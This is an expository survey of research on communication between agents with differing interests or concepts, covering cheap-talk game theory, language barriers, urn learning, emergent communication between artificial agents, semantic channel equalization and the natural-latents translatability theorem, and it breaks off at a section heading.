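When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, categories get wider in the direction the sender wants to push the receiver. But this pattern is only weak evidence of conflict unless the observer knows how common each state is, because people with the same interests also use broader words for rarer states, as in the model of Crémer and colleagues.

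A better test is to change the stakes and see whether the messages change. In Kishishita and Tsujita's model, an employee knows how ambitious a project should be and reports this to a manager. The employee prefers more ambitious projects than the manager does, and the gap widens with the employee's potential, which neither of them knows. In one of their examples, the employee can credibly send three different messages after an unfavorable assessment of that potential, two if there is no assessment, and only one, which conveys nothing, after a favorable assessment. The employee's concepts are the same in all three cases, so only the conflict can explain the difference. (It also means that a firm can sometimes make better decisions by withholding assessments from its own managers.)

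The number of messages changes only in steps, so an observer should also watch the boundaries between them. If the warden's bias rose from 0.05 to 0.08, she could still use three messages, but the boundaries would fall from 0.133 and 0.467 to 0.013 and 0.347. A boundary that comes from what she can observe would not move with her bias.

Teaching the sender a new word also helps tell some cases apart. A sender who can make more distinctions than it has words for will use the new word, whereas the warden could not use a fourth word credibly. Her own behavior may be more revealing. If she moves her tent when the level reaches 0.3, she can evidently tell 0.3 from 0.2, although she uses the same message for both.

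If the receiver later learns the true level, it can check whether another of the sender's messages would have served it better. Between 0.133 and 0.183, the warden sends the middle message, but the campers' guess would have been closer if she had sent the lowest one. Between 0.467 and 0.517, she sends the highest message when the middle one would have brought their guess closer. These errors always favor the warden, whereas a sender who shared the campers' interests but couldn't see the boundary would err in both directions. The campers can't detect this bias from their average error, which is zero after every message.

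### Words the speaker doesn't understand

Agents with both conflicting interests and coarse concepts sometimes report more honestly than agents with conflicting interests alone. Hagenbach and Koessler (2019), in *Partial Language Competence*, study agents who can say and hear every word but understand only some of them. They use Jehiel and Koessler's analogy partition to group together all the words an agent doesn't understand. The agent knows only what happens on average across that group.

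Their example is a French tourist in a Chinese restaurant who can't read the menu. The tourist can point to any line, but knows only that three quarters of the dishes served are rice and the rest are noodles. Whichever line the tourist considers, the expected result is rice with probability 3/4. In general, a sender who understands the set of words λ expects any other word to have the effect

Σ Pr(*m* | *m* not in λ) × (the receiver's response to *m*),

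where the sum runs over the words outside λ and the weights reflect how often senders use them. Likewise, a receiver draws the same conclusion from every word it doesn't understand. In equilibrium, each agent chooses the best strategy given these coarse expectations, which are correct on average.

In the first of two applications, a job candidate wants a recruiter to form the highest possible estimate of the candidate's ability. If both understood every word, no message could be informative, because all candidates would use whichever words made the best impression. Hagenbach and Koessler assume instead that the recruiter understands all the technical jargon, while candidates understand it only up to their own level.

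Take six equally common levels of ability, with a word for each. In one equilibrium, everyone at level 4 or above uses word 4, and everyone below picks at random from the words above their own level. The recruiter then makes these estimates:

| Word | Who uses it | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Some candidates at level 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Some at levels 1 and 2 | 1.56 |
| 4 | Everyone at levels 4 to 6, and some at levels 1 to 3 | 4.41 |
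| 5 or 6 | Some at levels 1 to 3 | 2.17 |

The most advanced jargon makes a poor impression because only bluffers use it. Candidates at level 4 or above know that word 4 works best. A candidate at level 3 knows that word 3 would lead to an estimate of 1.56, but can't tell words 4, 5 and 6 apart. Together these three words lead to an average estimate of 3.76, so the candidate bluffs by picking one at random. This leads to an estimate of only 2.92 on average, because words 5 and 6 reveal the bluff, but that is still better than the 1.56 from telling the truth.

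The recruiter learns a good deal despite the bluffing. The average squared error of its estimates is 1.44, compared with 2.92 if it learned nothing. There is an equilibrium like this for every threshold, so the candidates' use of word 4 is a convention. But the recruiter can never distinguish the top two levels. A candidate at level 5 fails to understand only word 6, so the average response to the words it doesn't understand is the exact response to word 6. It therefore knows as much about the recruiter's responses as a candidate at level 6 does, and would copy anything that worked better.

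In the second application, the bias is again moderate. Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and candidates want the recruiter's estimate to be only 0.05 too high (*b* = 0.05), because a larger exaggeration would get them a job they couldn't do. Hagenbach and Koessler show that in one equilibrium, everyone below a threshold of 1 − 4*b* reports their ability exactly, and everyone above it uses the word for the threshold. Here the threshold is 0.8, and the recruiter's estimate for the top group is 0.9.

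A candidate whose ability is 0.4 would like an estimate of 0.45, but doesn't understand the word that would produce it. The words the candidate doesn't understand lead to estimates from 0.4 to 0.9, averaging 0.7. Using one of them would mean an expected loss of 0.091, compared with 0.0025 for telling the truth. Low-ability candidates are honest here because bluffing might produce a higher estimate than they want, whereas they bluffed in the first application because no estimate could be too high for them.

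Both sides do better in this equilibrium than in any standard one. In a standard equilibrium, the top interval is at least 4*b* long, and the reports below it are also coarse. Here the recruiter's average loss is 0.0007 instead of 0.0159.

The candidates are honest only because they don't know what an exaggeration would achieve. If they learned how the recruiter responds to each word, the candidate at 0.4 would claim 0.45, and candidates could again credibly convey at most three intervals. When interests differ, teaching a speaker how the listener interprets words can therefore make the speaker's reports less informative.

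Such ignorance may not last. Hagenbach and Koessler suggest that agents learn from feedback that lumps together all the words they don't understand. A candidate who went to many interviews and remembered which words had worked would soon have better information than such feedback provides.

### Whether a word can serve as evidence

*Language Barriers* instead assumes that speakers can't use words outside their competence. Hagenbach and Koessler point out that under this assumption the same set-up allows full disclosure. The recruiter takes each word to mean exactly the level it names, and each candidate uses the most advanced word available, because a less advanced one would lower the recruiter's estimate.

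The two models therefore differ on whether someone can use a word without understanding it. A candidate can memorize a technical term, but can't easily memorize the answers to unexpected questions about it. Hagenbach and Koessler's model fits an interviewer who reads only a written application, and *Language Barriers* becomes a better fit when the interviewer asks follow-up questions.

Full disclosure also requires the missing words to be the ones candidates would want to misuse. If candidates wanted to seem less able than they were, perhaps to avoid extra work, they could all use the simpler words, and listeners could not infer their ability from their vocabulary.

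### When language barriers help

The receiver's doubt about the sender's vocabulary can lower the average loss when their interests differ, though it raised the loss when their interests coincided. If the warden's bias is 0.3, it is too large for even two messages to be credible, so the campers learn nothing and their average loss is 0.083. Now suppose there is a 13.5% chance that the warden doesn't know the word "high" and has to stay silent at every level.

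There is then an equilibrium in which a warden who knows the word "high" says it above 0.133 and otherwise stays silent. The campers guess 0.567 when they hear "high" and 0.3 after silence, because the warden may simply lack the word. At the cutoff she would like a guess of 0.433, halfway between the two. If the campers knew that she had the word, they would guess only 0.067 after silence, and at the cutoff she would say "high" instead. Their doubt raises the guess after silence enough that she sometimes prefers to stay silent. Her use of "high" therefore becomes informative, and the average loss falls to 0.070.

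A neutral mediator who listened to the warden and advised the campers could do no better. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved that no mediator can reduce the receiver's average loss in this game below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.070 here. *Language Barriers* shows that the right doubt about the sender's vocabulary reaches this limit without a mediator, as does the right doubt about the receiver's ability to tell words apart. The table compares the receiver's average loss in each case, along with Hagenbach and Koessler's equilibrium:

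| Bias | Best standard equilibrium | Best with a mediator, or with the right doubt about vocabulary | Sender understands only words up to its own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0007 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0053 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0427 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |

Mediation helps very little when the conflict of interest is small. At biases below about 0.22, partial understanding does better than any mediator because it takes away the sender's knowledge of how to mislead, which mediation leaves intact.

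The doubt has to be the right size, and nobody in these models chooses it. With a finite vocabulary, the right amount of doubt depends on the bias. *Language Barriers* describes a single distribution of vocabularies that works for every bias, but it requires infinitely many words. These results therefore show that a language barrier isn't always harmful, but they give little reason to create one.

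Giovannoni and Xiong (2019), in *Communication under language barriers*, prove that for any payoffs, there are some language barriers whose best equilibrium is at least as good as any equilibrium without barriers, and sometimes strictly better. They also prove that if the sender can send several messages instead of one, the agents can reproduce any equilibrium outcome available without barriers.

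Sending several messages can get around a barrier. The sexton had two of his three flags available, but Revere didn't know which two, so a single flag could succeed at most five times in six. If the sexton can hoist one flag after another, the two men can agree that the same flag twice means land and two different flags mean sea. This works whichever flag is missing. Extra messages don't remove the limit caused by differing interests, however. A warden with a bias of 0.05 could still convey at most three intervals, no matter how many flags she hoisted.

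A shortage of words can also change how much a mediator helps. In *Mediated communication with coarse messages*, Le Treust and Tomala (2024) find that a mediator never reduces the set of possible equilibrium outcomes when messages are coarse. They also give conditions under which a mediator strictly helps and conditions under which the agents don't need one.

### Persuading with few words

The warden's problem was that she couldn't commit to a way of reporting. Aybas and Turkel study senders who can commit but have to use a fixed set of categories. In one of their examples, a loan officer decides how to investigate borrowers and then has to summarize the result in one of the bank's internal grades. They cite a survey of the fifty largest US banks in which the number of grades ranged from two to the low twenties.

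Suppose there are four kinds of borrower, making up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of applicants, and each kind suits a different loan. The bank's credit committee approves a loan only if it is at least 75% sure that the loan suits the borrower. The loan officer wants as many approvals as possible, regardless of which loans they are for.

With two grades, the officer's best plan is to put every borrower of the most common kind in one grade and add others until the committee is exactly 75% sure. This gets 53% of applicants approved (0.4/0.75). The committee gains nothing, because at 75% it is indifferent between approving and rejecting.

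With three grades, the officer can give each of the three most common kinds its own grade and spread the fourth kind among them in proportion to how common they are. The committee is then 90% sure of the right loan in every case and approves everyone. The third grade nearly doubles the officer's payoff and makes the reports useful to the committee. A fourth grade would not increase the officer's payoff, but it would let the committee identify the remaining 10%.

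With three grades, the officer doesn't need to commit to the plan, because every grade leads to an approval and the officer has no reason to assign the wrong one. With two grades, an officer who hadn't committed would give everyone the grade that gets approved, and the committee would stop trusting that grade. A richer vocabulary can therefore make a self-interested sender more credible, if it lets the sender tell the truth without giving up anything it wants.

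### Small doubts about motives

All these models assume that the receiver knows how biased the sender is. In *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, Miura and Yamashita (2018) ask what happens if both agents know only that the bias is tiny. Their example is a letter of recommendation that calls a candidate "very good". An employer will take this at face value or discount it, depending on whether they trust the writer. A sincere writer who expects the employer to discount the praise may therefore write "extremely good", which gives employers more reason to discount letters.

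Suppose it is common knowledge that the bias is at most ε in either direction, and that the level can be any number. The most trusting senders and receivers believe that there is no bias, so they communicate perfectly. A slightly biased sender who expects a trusting receiver shifts the report by up to ε. A receiver who expects that sender corrects for the shift it suspects, so its action can be off by ε if it suspects wrongly. The next sender adjusts for this correction, the next receiver adjusts for the sender's adjustment, and the possible error grows to 2ε. After *k* rounds it is *k*ε. Since the number of rounds is unlimited, the possible error is too, however small ε is.

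This argument relies on agents having mistaken beliefs about each other, but Miura and Yamashita also construct a case in which everyone starts from the same probabilities. With ε = 0.1, a biased sender expects the receiver to discount its report heavily, so it exaggerates by 900 times the bias. Usually the receiver knows the bias and corrects for it exactly. But about one time in a thousand, a receiver who believes there is no bias takes the report literally, and its action can be off by as much as 90. The receiver's average loss is 2.7, and it would be larger if ε were smaller.

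This is only one equilibrium of a specially constructed game, in which every level on an endless scale is equally likely, so it doesn't show that small doubts usually have such large effects. But it contrasts with Blume's 2018 finding that when interests coincide, small enough doubts about vocabulary do negligible harm.

Miura and Yamashita prove that the error can be unlimited only if different receivers interpret the same message differently and different senders expect different reactions to it. If all receivers drew the same conclusion from "very good", or all senders expected the same response to it, the error would be bounded.

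## How repeated interaction changes the categories and the code

Knowing that a code is an equilibrium doesn't explain how agents arrive at it. People and machines often do so by trial and error, and chance can determine which code they end up with and even which categories their words stand for.

### Learning from success

The simplest model of this process uses urns and requires no reasoning. Suppose the sexton and Paul Revere have agreed on nothing. The sexton has an urn for each route the British might take, and each contains one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each number of lanterns, and each contains one ball marked "land" and one marked "sea". Every night they go through the same steps:

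1. The British come by land or by sea, with equal probability.
2. The sexton draws a ball from the urn for that route and hangs the number of lanterns marked on it.
3. Revere draws a ball from the urn for that number of lanterns and defends the route marked on it.
4. If the defense is right, each man puts his ball back and adds another like it. If it is wrong, they only put the balls back.

On the first night, the sexton and Revere have a 1/2 chance of success. Suppose the British come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere defends the land route. The sexton's land urn now has two "one lantern" balls and one "two lanterns" ball, and Revere's one-lantern urn has two "land" balls and one "sea" ball. The next time the British come by land, the chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or 0.61. If they come by sea, it is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2), or 0.42, because Revere is now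 more likely to defend the land route when he sees one lantern. The average is 0.514, slightly better than chance. When the British come by sea, two lanterns now succeed more often than one, so the sexton's sea urn tends to gain more "two lanterns" balls. This makes him more likely to use a different signal for each route.

Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states and two signals, agents who learn this way move from babbling to a perfect code with probability 1. With more states, or when one state is much more common than the other, agents can get stuck with a poor code.

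Urn learning requires both men to find out whether the defense was right. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) argues against using such feedback to explain how communication began, because people can't confirm that they understood each other unless they can already communicate. This objection is weak in Revere's case, because he will see where the British land, but it is stronger when someone is trying to describe a feeling. In the paper's model, a large population develops a code without any feedback on success. Its members learn to behave predictably in a given situation, and their psychological states are aligned before anyone signals.

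### Two villages on one river

Groups that care about different things naturally develop different words, like the soil scientist and the tax office. It is more surprising that identical groups can do so too. Suppose two villages learn by urns to signal three equally likely water levels, using three signals and three acts. Each can get stuck in the kind of equilibrium that Skyrms describes, where two states share a signal and the other state has two synonyms. Early luck can make the upper village merge levels 1 and 2, and the lower village merge levels 1 and 3:

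| Water level | Upper village's signal | Lower village's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X |
| 2 | A | Y or Z |
| 3 | B or C | X |

No signal or whole statement in one village has a translation in the other, because the upper village can say only "1 or 2" and "3", and the lower village only "1 or 3" and "2". The common coarsening has a single category, and the two villages' categories share only 0.25 bits of mutual information. Yet a traveler who heard both signals would always know the level. For example, "A" and "X" together can only mean level 1. The traveler could therefore act correctly every time, while each village does so two times in three.

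In milder cases, some words have no equivalent in the other village, but whole messages do. Suppose there are four levels, and each village has two watchers with two signals each. In both villages, one watcher signals whether the level is odd or even. The other watcher separates {1,2} from {3,4} in the upper village and {1,4} from {2,3} in the lower. Either way, the two signals together identify the level, so every complete message has a translation, but no single signal in the upper village means "1 or 4". Simulated watchers usually learn to divide the work in a similar way, and those that don't still succeed about three quarters of the time.

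### Can both languages be faithful?

Newton's and Einstein's theories both use the word "mass", but Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called the languages of such theories incommensurable. He argued that because no neutral language describes what the world is really like, it makes no sense to say that a later theory matches the world better than an earlier one.

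The two villages suggest that two languages can be incommensurable and still describe the same world faithfully. Their languages cannot be translated into each other, but "A" reliably indicates level 1 or 2 and "X" reliably indicates level 1 or 3, so each description is incomplete but correct.

A language can also become more faithful as its users' needs become more demanding. Suppose the water can be 0, 1, 4 or 5 meters deep, and villagers add 2 − *d* balls after each act, where *d* is the difference in meters between the true depth and the depth the act suits. Confusing 0 with 1 adds a ball, but confusing 1 with 4 removes one. In simulations, villagers often learn to tell shallow water from deep, but not 0 from 1 or 4 from 5. If the rule then changes to 2 − 3*d* balls, confusing 0 with 1 removes a ball. When villagers learn a new code under this rule, it usually splits the old categories.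 The finer code is better under both rules.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, if a signal means only the states in which people send it, even babbling is true, so the villagers' success in acting on their signals is better evidence that their languages fit the world than faithfulness is. Second, success depends on what the villagers are trying to do, and a change of aims can produce a new code whose categories cut across the old ones. For example, if the best acts for 1 and 4 meters are swapped, villagers can go from one perfect code to another in which two of the four words have no translation in the first, and neither code is better for both sets of aims.

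The other weakness is that we can tell both villages are right only because our own language distinguishes all three levels. Kuhn was concerned with the best languages we have, and we have no richer language to check those against. The village example shows that incommensurable languages can both be faithful, but it doesn't refute his claim that we lack a neutral position from which to compare them.

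### Adapting to a partner's expectations

People who speak the same language can still misunderstand each other if different meanings come to mind first. Brochhagen's *Signaling Under Uncertainty* models a speaker who can use either a short ambiguous word, such as "bat" (the animal or the sports equipment), or a longer clear phrase. The speaker scores 1 for being understood and loses 0.1 for the effort of saying the short word or 0.4 for the long phrase. The long phrase therefore always scores 0.6, so the short word is better only if the speaker is more than 70% sure that the listener will understand it as intended.

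The listener goes by its own expectations, which the speaker doesn't know. After each exchange, both agents find out whether it succeeded. They come to expect a meaning more after a success and less after a failure. The speaker also revises its beliefs about the listener by Bayes' rule:

P(*e* | result) ∝ Pr(result | *e*) × P(*e*),

where *e* is one set of expectations the listener might have, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

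Suppose the speaker thinks the listener is equally likely to expect the animal 90% of the time or 10% of the time. It then gives "bat" a 50% chance of being understood as the animal. If it tries the word and the listener understands, it becomes 90% sure that the listener usually expects the animal, and gives the word an 82% chance of working again. With only a 50% chance of success at first, though, "bat" seems worse than the long phrase. A speaker that always chose the option that seemed better would never try "bat", and would learn nothing about the listener, because everyone understands the long phrases.

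Brochhagen simulated 10,000 pairs who started with random expectations and talked 50 times. In the table, a cautious speaker learns about the listener only from successes and failures. A bolder speaker also assumes that the listener is learning which meaning is more common:

| How often the more common meaning comes up | Cautious speaker's payoff | Bolder speaker's payoff | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
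| 50% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The best strategy is to use the short word for the more common meaning and a long phrase for the other. When the more common meaning comes up 70% of the time, this yields (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6), or 0.81. Bold speakers nearly always find this strategy when one meaning is clearly more common. When both are equally common, bold speakers overestimate how predictable the listener is and do worse than if they had always used long phrases. Many cautious speakers never discover that the short word would work.

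With cautious speakers, the pairs' expectations also converged, from an average divergence of about 0.15 to 0.004 or less, where 0 means identical. Partners didn't have to start with the same expectations, but they had to agree on what each word could mean. The model therefore explains how people settle on a use for an ambiguous word without changing their categories.

### Coordination without the same concepts

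In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) argue that people don't need the same concepts as long as their concepts are compatible. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one person has only ever met tiny dogs and another only large working dogs. They can tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home, and understand each other, though they picture very different animals.

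The difference would matter if one of them offered to bring the dog to the other's small apartment. Similarly, the fighter pilots and Army pilots over Iraq could both talk about "aircraft" without trouble until it mattered whether the word included helicopters. Whether two concepts are compatible depends on the decisions people base on them, so a long record of smooth conversation doesn't show that the next decision will be safe.

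Kabbach and Herbelot also tested the idea on whole vocabularies. They built models of word meaning from different collections of text, including samples of Wikipedia and a set of research papers. Each model represents a word by the words that occur near it, compressed into numerical dimensions. They then rotated and rescaled pairs of models to see how closely their words could match. The match was best when the models' dimensions were strongly correlated and got worse as the correlation fell, but it improved again when the dimensions were almost unrelated. They interpret this improvement as compatibility without agreement.

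The improvement almost disappeared when Kabbach and Herbelot removed words found in only one of two collections before compressing the data. In one pair of collections, such words made up 36% of one vocabulary and 62% of the other, but only 2% to 3% of the running text. They conclude that people's unique experiences can help them coordinate. A less interesting explanation is that some dimensions mostly describe words found in only one model, which leaves little room for the models to differ on the words they share. The study involves no communication, so the dog example supports the argument better than the word models do.

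### Machines with different senses

Experiments with artificial agents can vary what each agent perceives. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a sender that hears a sound, such as a dog barking, and a receiver that must pick the matching picture from several candidates. The agents exchange strings of zeros and ones, and the receiver can reply before choosing. In a comparison pair, both agents work with sounds.

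Short messages worked less well when the two agents used different senses. With five binary digits per message, that pair chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 87% for the pair that used only sound. With fifty digits, the figures were 85% and 87%. The codes were also hard for an outsider to interpret. The last digit was the same in the messages for every shape, but its effect depended on the digits around it, and flipping it in the message for a heart reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

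Pitzer and Mihai then took the sender from the mixed pair and gave it the receiver from the sound-only pair. At first they did no better than chance. Further training together fixed this, but at the expense of the sender's original partner:

| Passes through the training data | Accuracy with the original partner | Accuracy with the new partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
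| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

The sender and its new partner had learned separate codes, as the two villages did. Both worked with sounds, so different senses can't explain their initial failure. After 15 passes, their accuracy rose sharply once they had exchanged a first message, perhaps because the sender used the reply to work out which partner it had. All this training depended on feedback about which candidate was right.

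### Agreement without a shared reward

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed that feedback. Two agents look at the same photograph through visual systems that never change, and describe it in sequences of five symbols that are meaningless at first. The speaker proposes a caption, and the listener compares it with its own. The listener accepts the proposal with probability

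*r* = min(1, *p*(*v* | proposed caption) / *p*(*v* | own caption)),

where *v* is what the listener sees. If the proposed caption makes this half as probable as the listener's own caption does, the listener accepts it half the time. It then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles. They never learn whether a caption helped the other agent, but they do have to be looking at the same photograph.

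After training, each agent had to pick the right photograph out of ten from its partner's caption:

| The agents' visual systems | Similarity of what they see | Similarity of their captions | Right photograph chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Larger and smaller versions of one system | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| Two different systems | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

The larger and smaller versions of the same system together developed 39% fewer shared captions than two identical systems did, though each caption covered about as narrow a range of photographs. The two different systems developed far fewer captions, and each covered a broader range. The shared vocabulary thus shrank toward distinctions that both agents could make, much like a common coarsening. It also matched one agent's way of seeing more closely than the other's. These results come from only three runs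 for each pair of systems.

The listener's ability to refuse proposals was essential. When listeners with the larger and smaller versions accepted every proposal, their captions were still quite similar (0.77), but they used only about 4 different captions on average, compared with 91 under the normal rule. They chose the right photograph 16% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of communication, because two agents can agree closely while using too few captions to tell the photographs apart.

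This caution applies to Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, who used a similar game to study words for emotions. Each agent received recordings of actors' faces and voices, along with a simulated bodily signal for how pleasant and how arousing the experience was. The agents could exchange one of nine signs for each experience. The table gives their agreement on signs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

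| Agent B's bodily signal | No communication | Listener may refuse | Listener always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as agent A's | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Happiness feels unpleasant | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Weak sense of pleasantness | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Weak sense of arousal | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| No bodily signal for either agent | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The rise from 0.01 to 0.51 doesn't by itself show that the agents' categories changed, because agents who have never interacted number their signs arbitrarily and would score about zero even if they sorted every experience in the same way. Better evidence comes from a measure that ignores the numbering and compares each agent's categories with the emotions the actors were portraying. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, communication raised agent A's score from 0.28 to 0.41 and agent B's from 0.21 to 0.35. The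 agents therefore changed how they sorted experiences as well as which signs they used.

Communication hardly changed the two agents' internal representations. Their similarity was 0.18 without communication and 0.22 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the narrow channel. Each sign, chosen from nine, carries at most 3.2 bits, while each experience consists of about 25,000 numbers.

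Communication also helped agents with very different bodies, though not equally. An agent with a weak sense of arousal raised its score for matching the portrayed emotions from 0.09 to 0.20. Its partner scored 0.34, which was better than learning alone but worse than the 0.41 it scored with a partner like itself. These results warrant caution because Zhang and colleagues generated the bodily signals from the emotion each actor was portraying, which gave the agents a noisy clue to the right answer.

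### Correcting messages between fixed codes

Retraining can be impractical for devices that have other partners or little power to spare. *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2025) contrasts retraining with semantic channel equalization, a wireless engineering technique that converts the messages instead. Both agents keep their own codes, so the sender can still talk to its original partner, and the problem that Pitzer and Mihai found doesn't arise.

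The messages here are points in a space, and each agent's training has divided that space into regions with different meanings. Sana and Calvanese Strinati take one of the sender's regions, *P*, and the receiver's region with the corresponding meaning, *Q*. They measure how well a transformation *T* moves messages from one to the other:

ρ(*T*) = Pr(*T*(*x*) is in *Q* | *x* is in *P*).

If *T* leaves messages unchanged, this is the overlap between the regions. Suppose the messages are single numbers, and the receiver reads anything above 3 as "odd" and anything below 3 as "even". If the sender's messages for the digit 7 are spread evenly between 2 and 4, half of them fall in the "odd" region, so ρ is 1/2. Adding 1 to each message moves them all above 3 and raises ρ to 1.

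To find such transformations, Sana and Calvanese Strinati collect sample messages from each pair of corresponding regions. They work out how to move the sender's samples onto the receiver's with the least total movement (an optimal transport problem) and fit a formula of the form *T*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b* to the result. This gives one transformation for each of the sender's categories. The sender then estimates which category a new observation belongs to and applies the transformation most likely to put the message in the right region.

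Equalization was tested on a sender trained to report handwritten digits and a receiver trained to tell odd from even. With partners trained alongside them, the digit sender achieved 78.4% accuracy and the odd-even receiver 94.4%. When paired with each other, they achieved 40.4%, worse than guessing. Equalization raised this to 90%, even with noise as strong as the signal.

Every digit is either odd or even, so each of the sender's categories fits inside one of the receiver's, and only the codes were mismatched. The river sender who has seen {3,4} has a different problem, which no transformation can solve, because the data-processing inequality applies to transformed messages too. The method assumes that each of the sender's categories corresponds to just one of the receiver's.

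Translating messages so that the receiver acts well sometimes works better than preserving their intended meaning. Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024), in *Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*, studied a sender that guides a scout across a grid to a treasure. Two pairs that had learned the task separately under the same conditions divided the message space differently. When a sender from one pair guided a scout from the other, it worked better to choose message transformations by the value of the scout's next move than by whether the scout made the move the sender intended. For example, if the treasure is up and to the right, a scout that misreads "up" as "right" still gets closer.

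Equalization requires shared examples, but not feedback on each message. *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) calls these examples semantic pilots. Its method adjusts the correction until the messages the receiver gets for them are as close as possible to the ones it expects. The version that optimizes for good actions also needs an estimate of how useful each action would be. Examples are easy to find for handwritten digits, because both devices can process the same image and someone can say which digits are odd. Nobody can supply the examples if the receiver has no category that corresponds to the sender's.

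## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A translation between two fixed codes works only if each agent has categories that correspond to the other's. Agents who live in the same world and have to predict the same things may still lack such categories. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasized, two theories can make exactly the same predictions and explain them in completely different ways.

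Psychologists face a version of this problem when they explain people's scores on many tests with a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) points out that the factors remain indeterminate even if the researcher knows how many there are and has ruled out rotating them into new combinations.

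In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another agent's. They represent a concept as a latent variable, a quantity in an agent's world-model that the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. They are encouraged by how well language works in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it.

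### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They give the same probability to every combination of values, but they may use different latent variables to explain why the observables are related. For example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ might be the detailed states of two separated parts of a gas that has settled to a single temperature. Fast molecules in one part are evidence of fast molecules in the other, because both are signs that the gas is hot.

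A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) × P(*x*₂ | λ).

Temperature does this. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules on the right by studying those on the left.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Temperature does this too, because either part of the gas contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate.

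Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete list of the molecules on the left mediates, but nobody could work it out from those on the right. The statement "this is a gas" is redundant, but it doesn't explain why the two parts resemble each other.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

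Let Λ be any mediator and Γ any redundant latent. The proof that Λ determines Γ takes four steps:

1. Someone who sees only *X*₁ and someone else who sees only *X*₂ can each work out Γ, and their answers always match.
2. Suppose Λ does not determine Γ. Then for some value of Λ, Γ could be either *a* or *b*, with probabilities *p* and *q* that are both above zero.
3. Given that value of Λ, the observables are independent, so the two people's answers are independent too. The first person therefore answers *a* while the second answers *b* with probability *p* × *q*, which is above zero.
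4. This contradicts the first step, so Λ must determine Γ.

In the gas, anything that fully explains why the two parts resemble each other must therefore reveal the temperature. The proof needs two observables because it compares the answers obtained from each.

### The translatability theorem

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, as long as his mediates between the same two observables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that hers does too, and prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

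The "if" follows directly from the previous result. Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator, so his determines hers.

The "only if" follows from two awkward latents that Bob could choose. He could use *X*₁ itself, which counts as a mediator because once he knows *X*₁, it can no longer vary with *X*₂. In the gas example, he would explain the heat on the right by listing every molecule on the left, which is clumsy but predicts as well as Alice's latent. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, her latent must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ too. That makes it redundant, and therefore natural.

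In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader noted that the theorem must assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise a constant would pass the test, since any latent trivially determines a constant.

The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. For example, Alice can calculate the temperature from Bob's list of molecules, but Bob can't recover the list from the temperature. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other.

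This asymmetry can help with coarse concepts. Suppose two gauges both show a river's exact level, from 1 to 6. The exact level is then a natural latent, but "low", meaning a level of 1, 2 or 3, is not, because someone who knows only that the river is low still learns the second reading by looking at the first. "Low" is redundant, however, since either gauge alone shows whether the river is low. Any model that fully explains why the gauges agree must therefore contain enough information to tell whether the river is low, even if it has no term for this. A reader made the same point about people whose concepts are coarser than an AI system's, but added that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine.

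Wentworth and Lorell also hope that scientists can use natural latents to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new one explains every connection between them, then the new theory's latents determine any natural latent of the old one. This partly answers Kuhn, because it requires no neutral language for hidden quantities like mass. But both theories must describe the observations in the same way, and a follower of Kuhn could dispute that they do.

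### When the conditions hold only approximately

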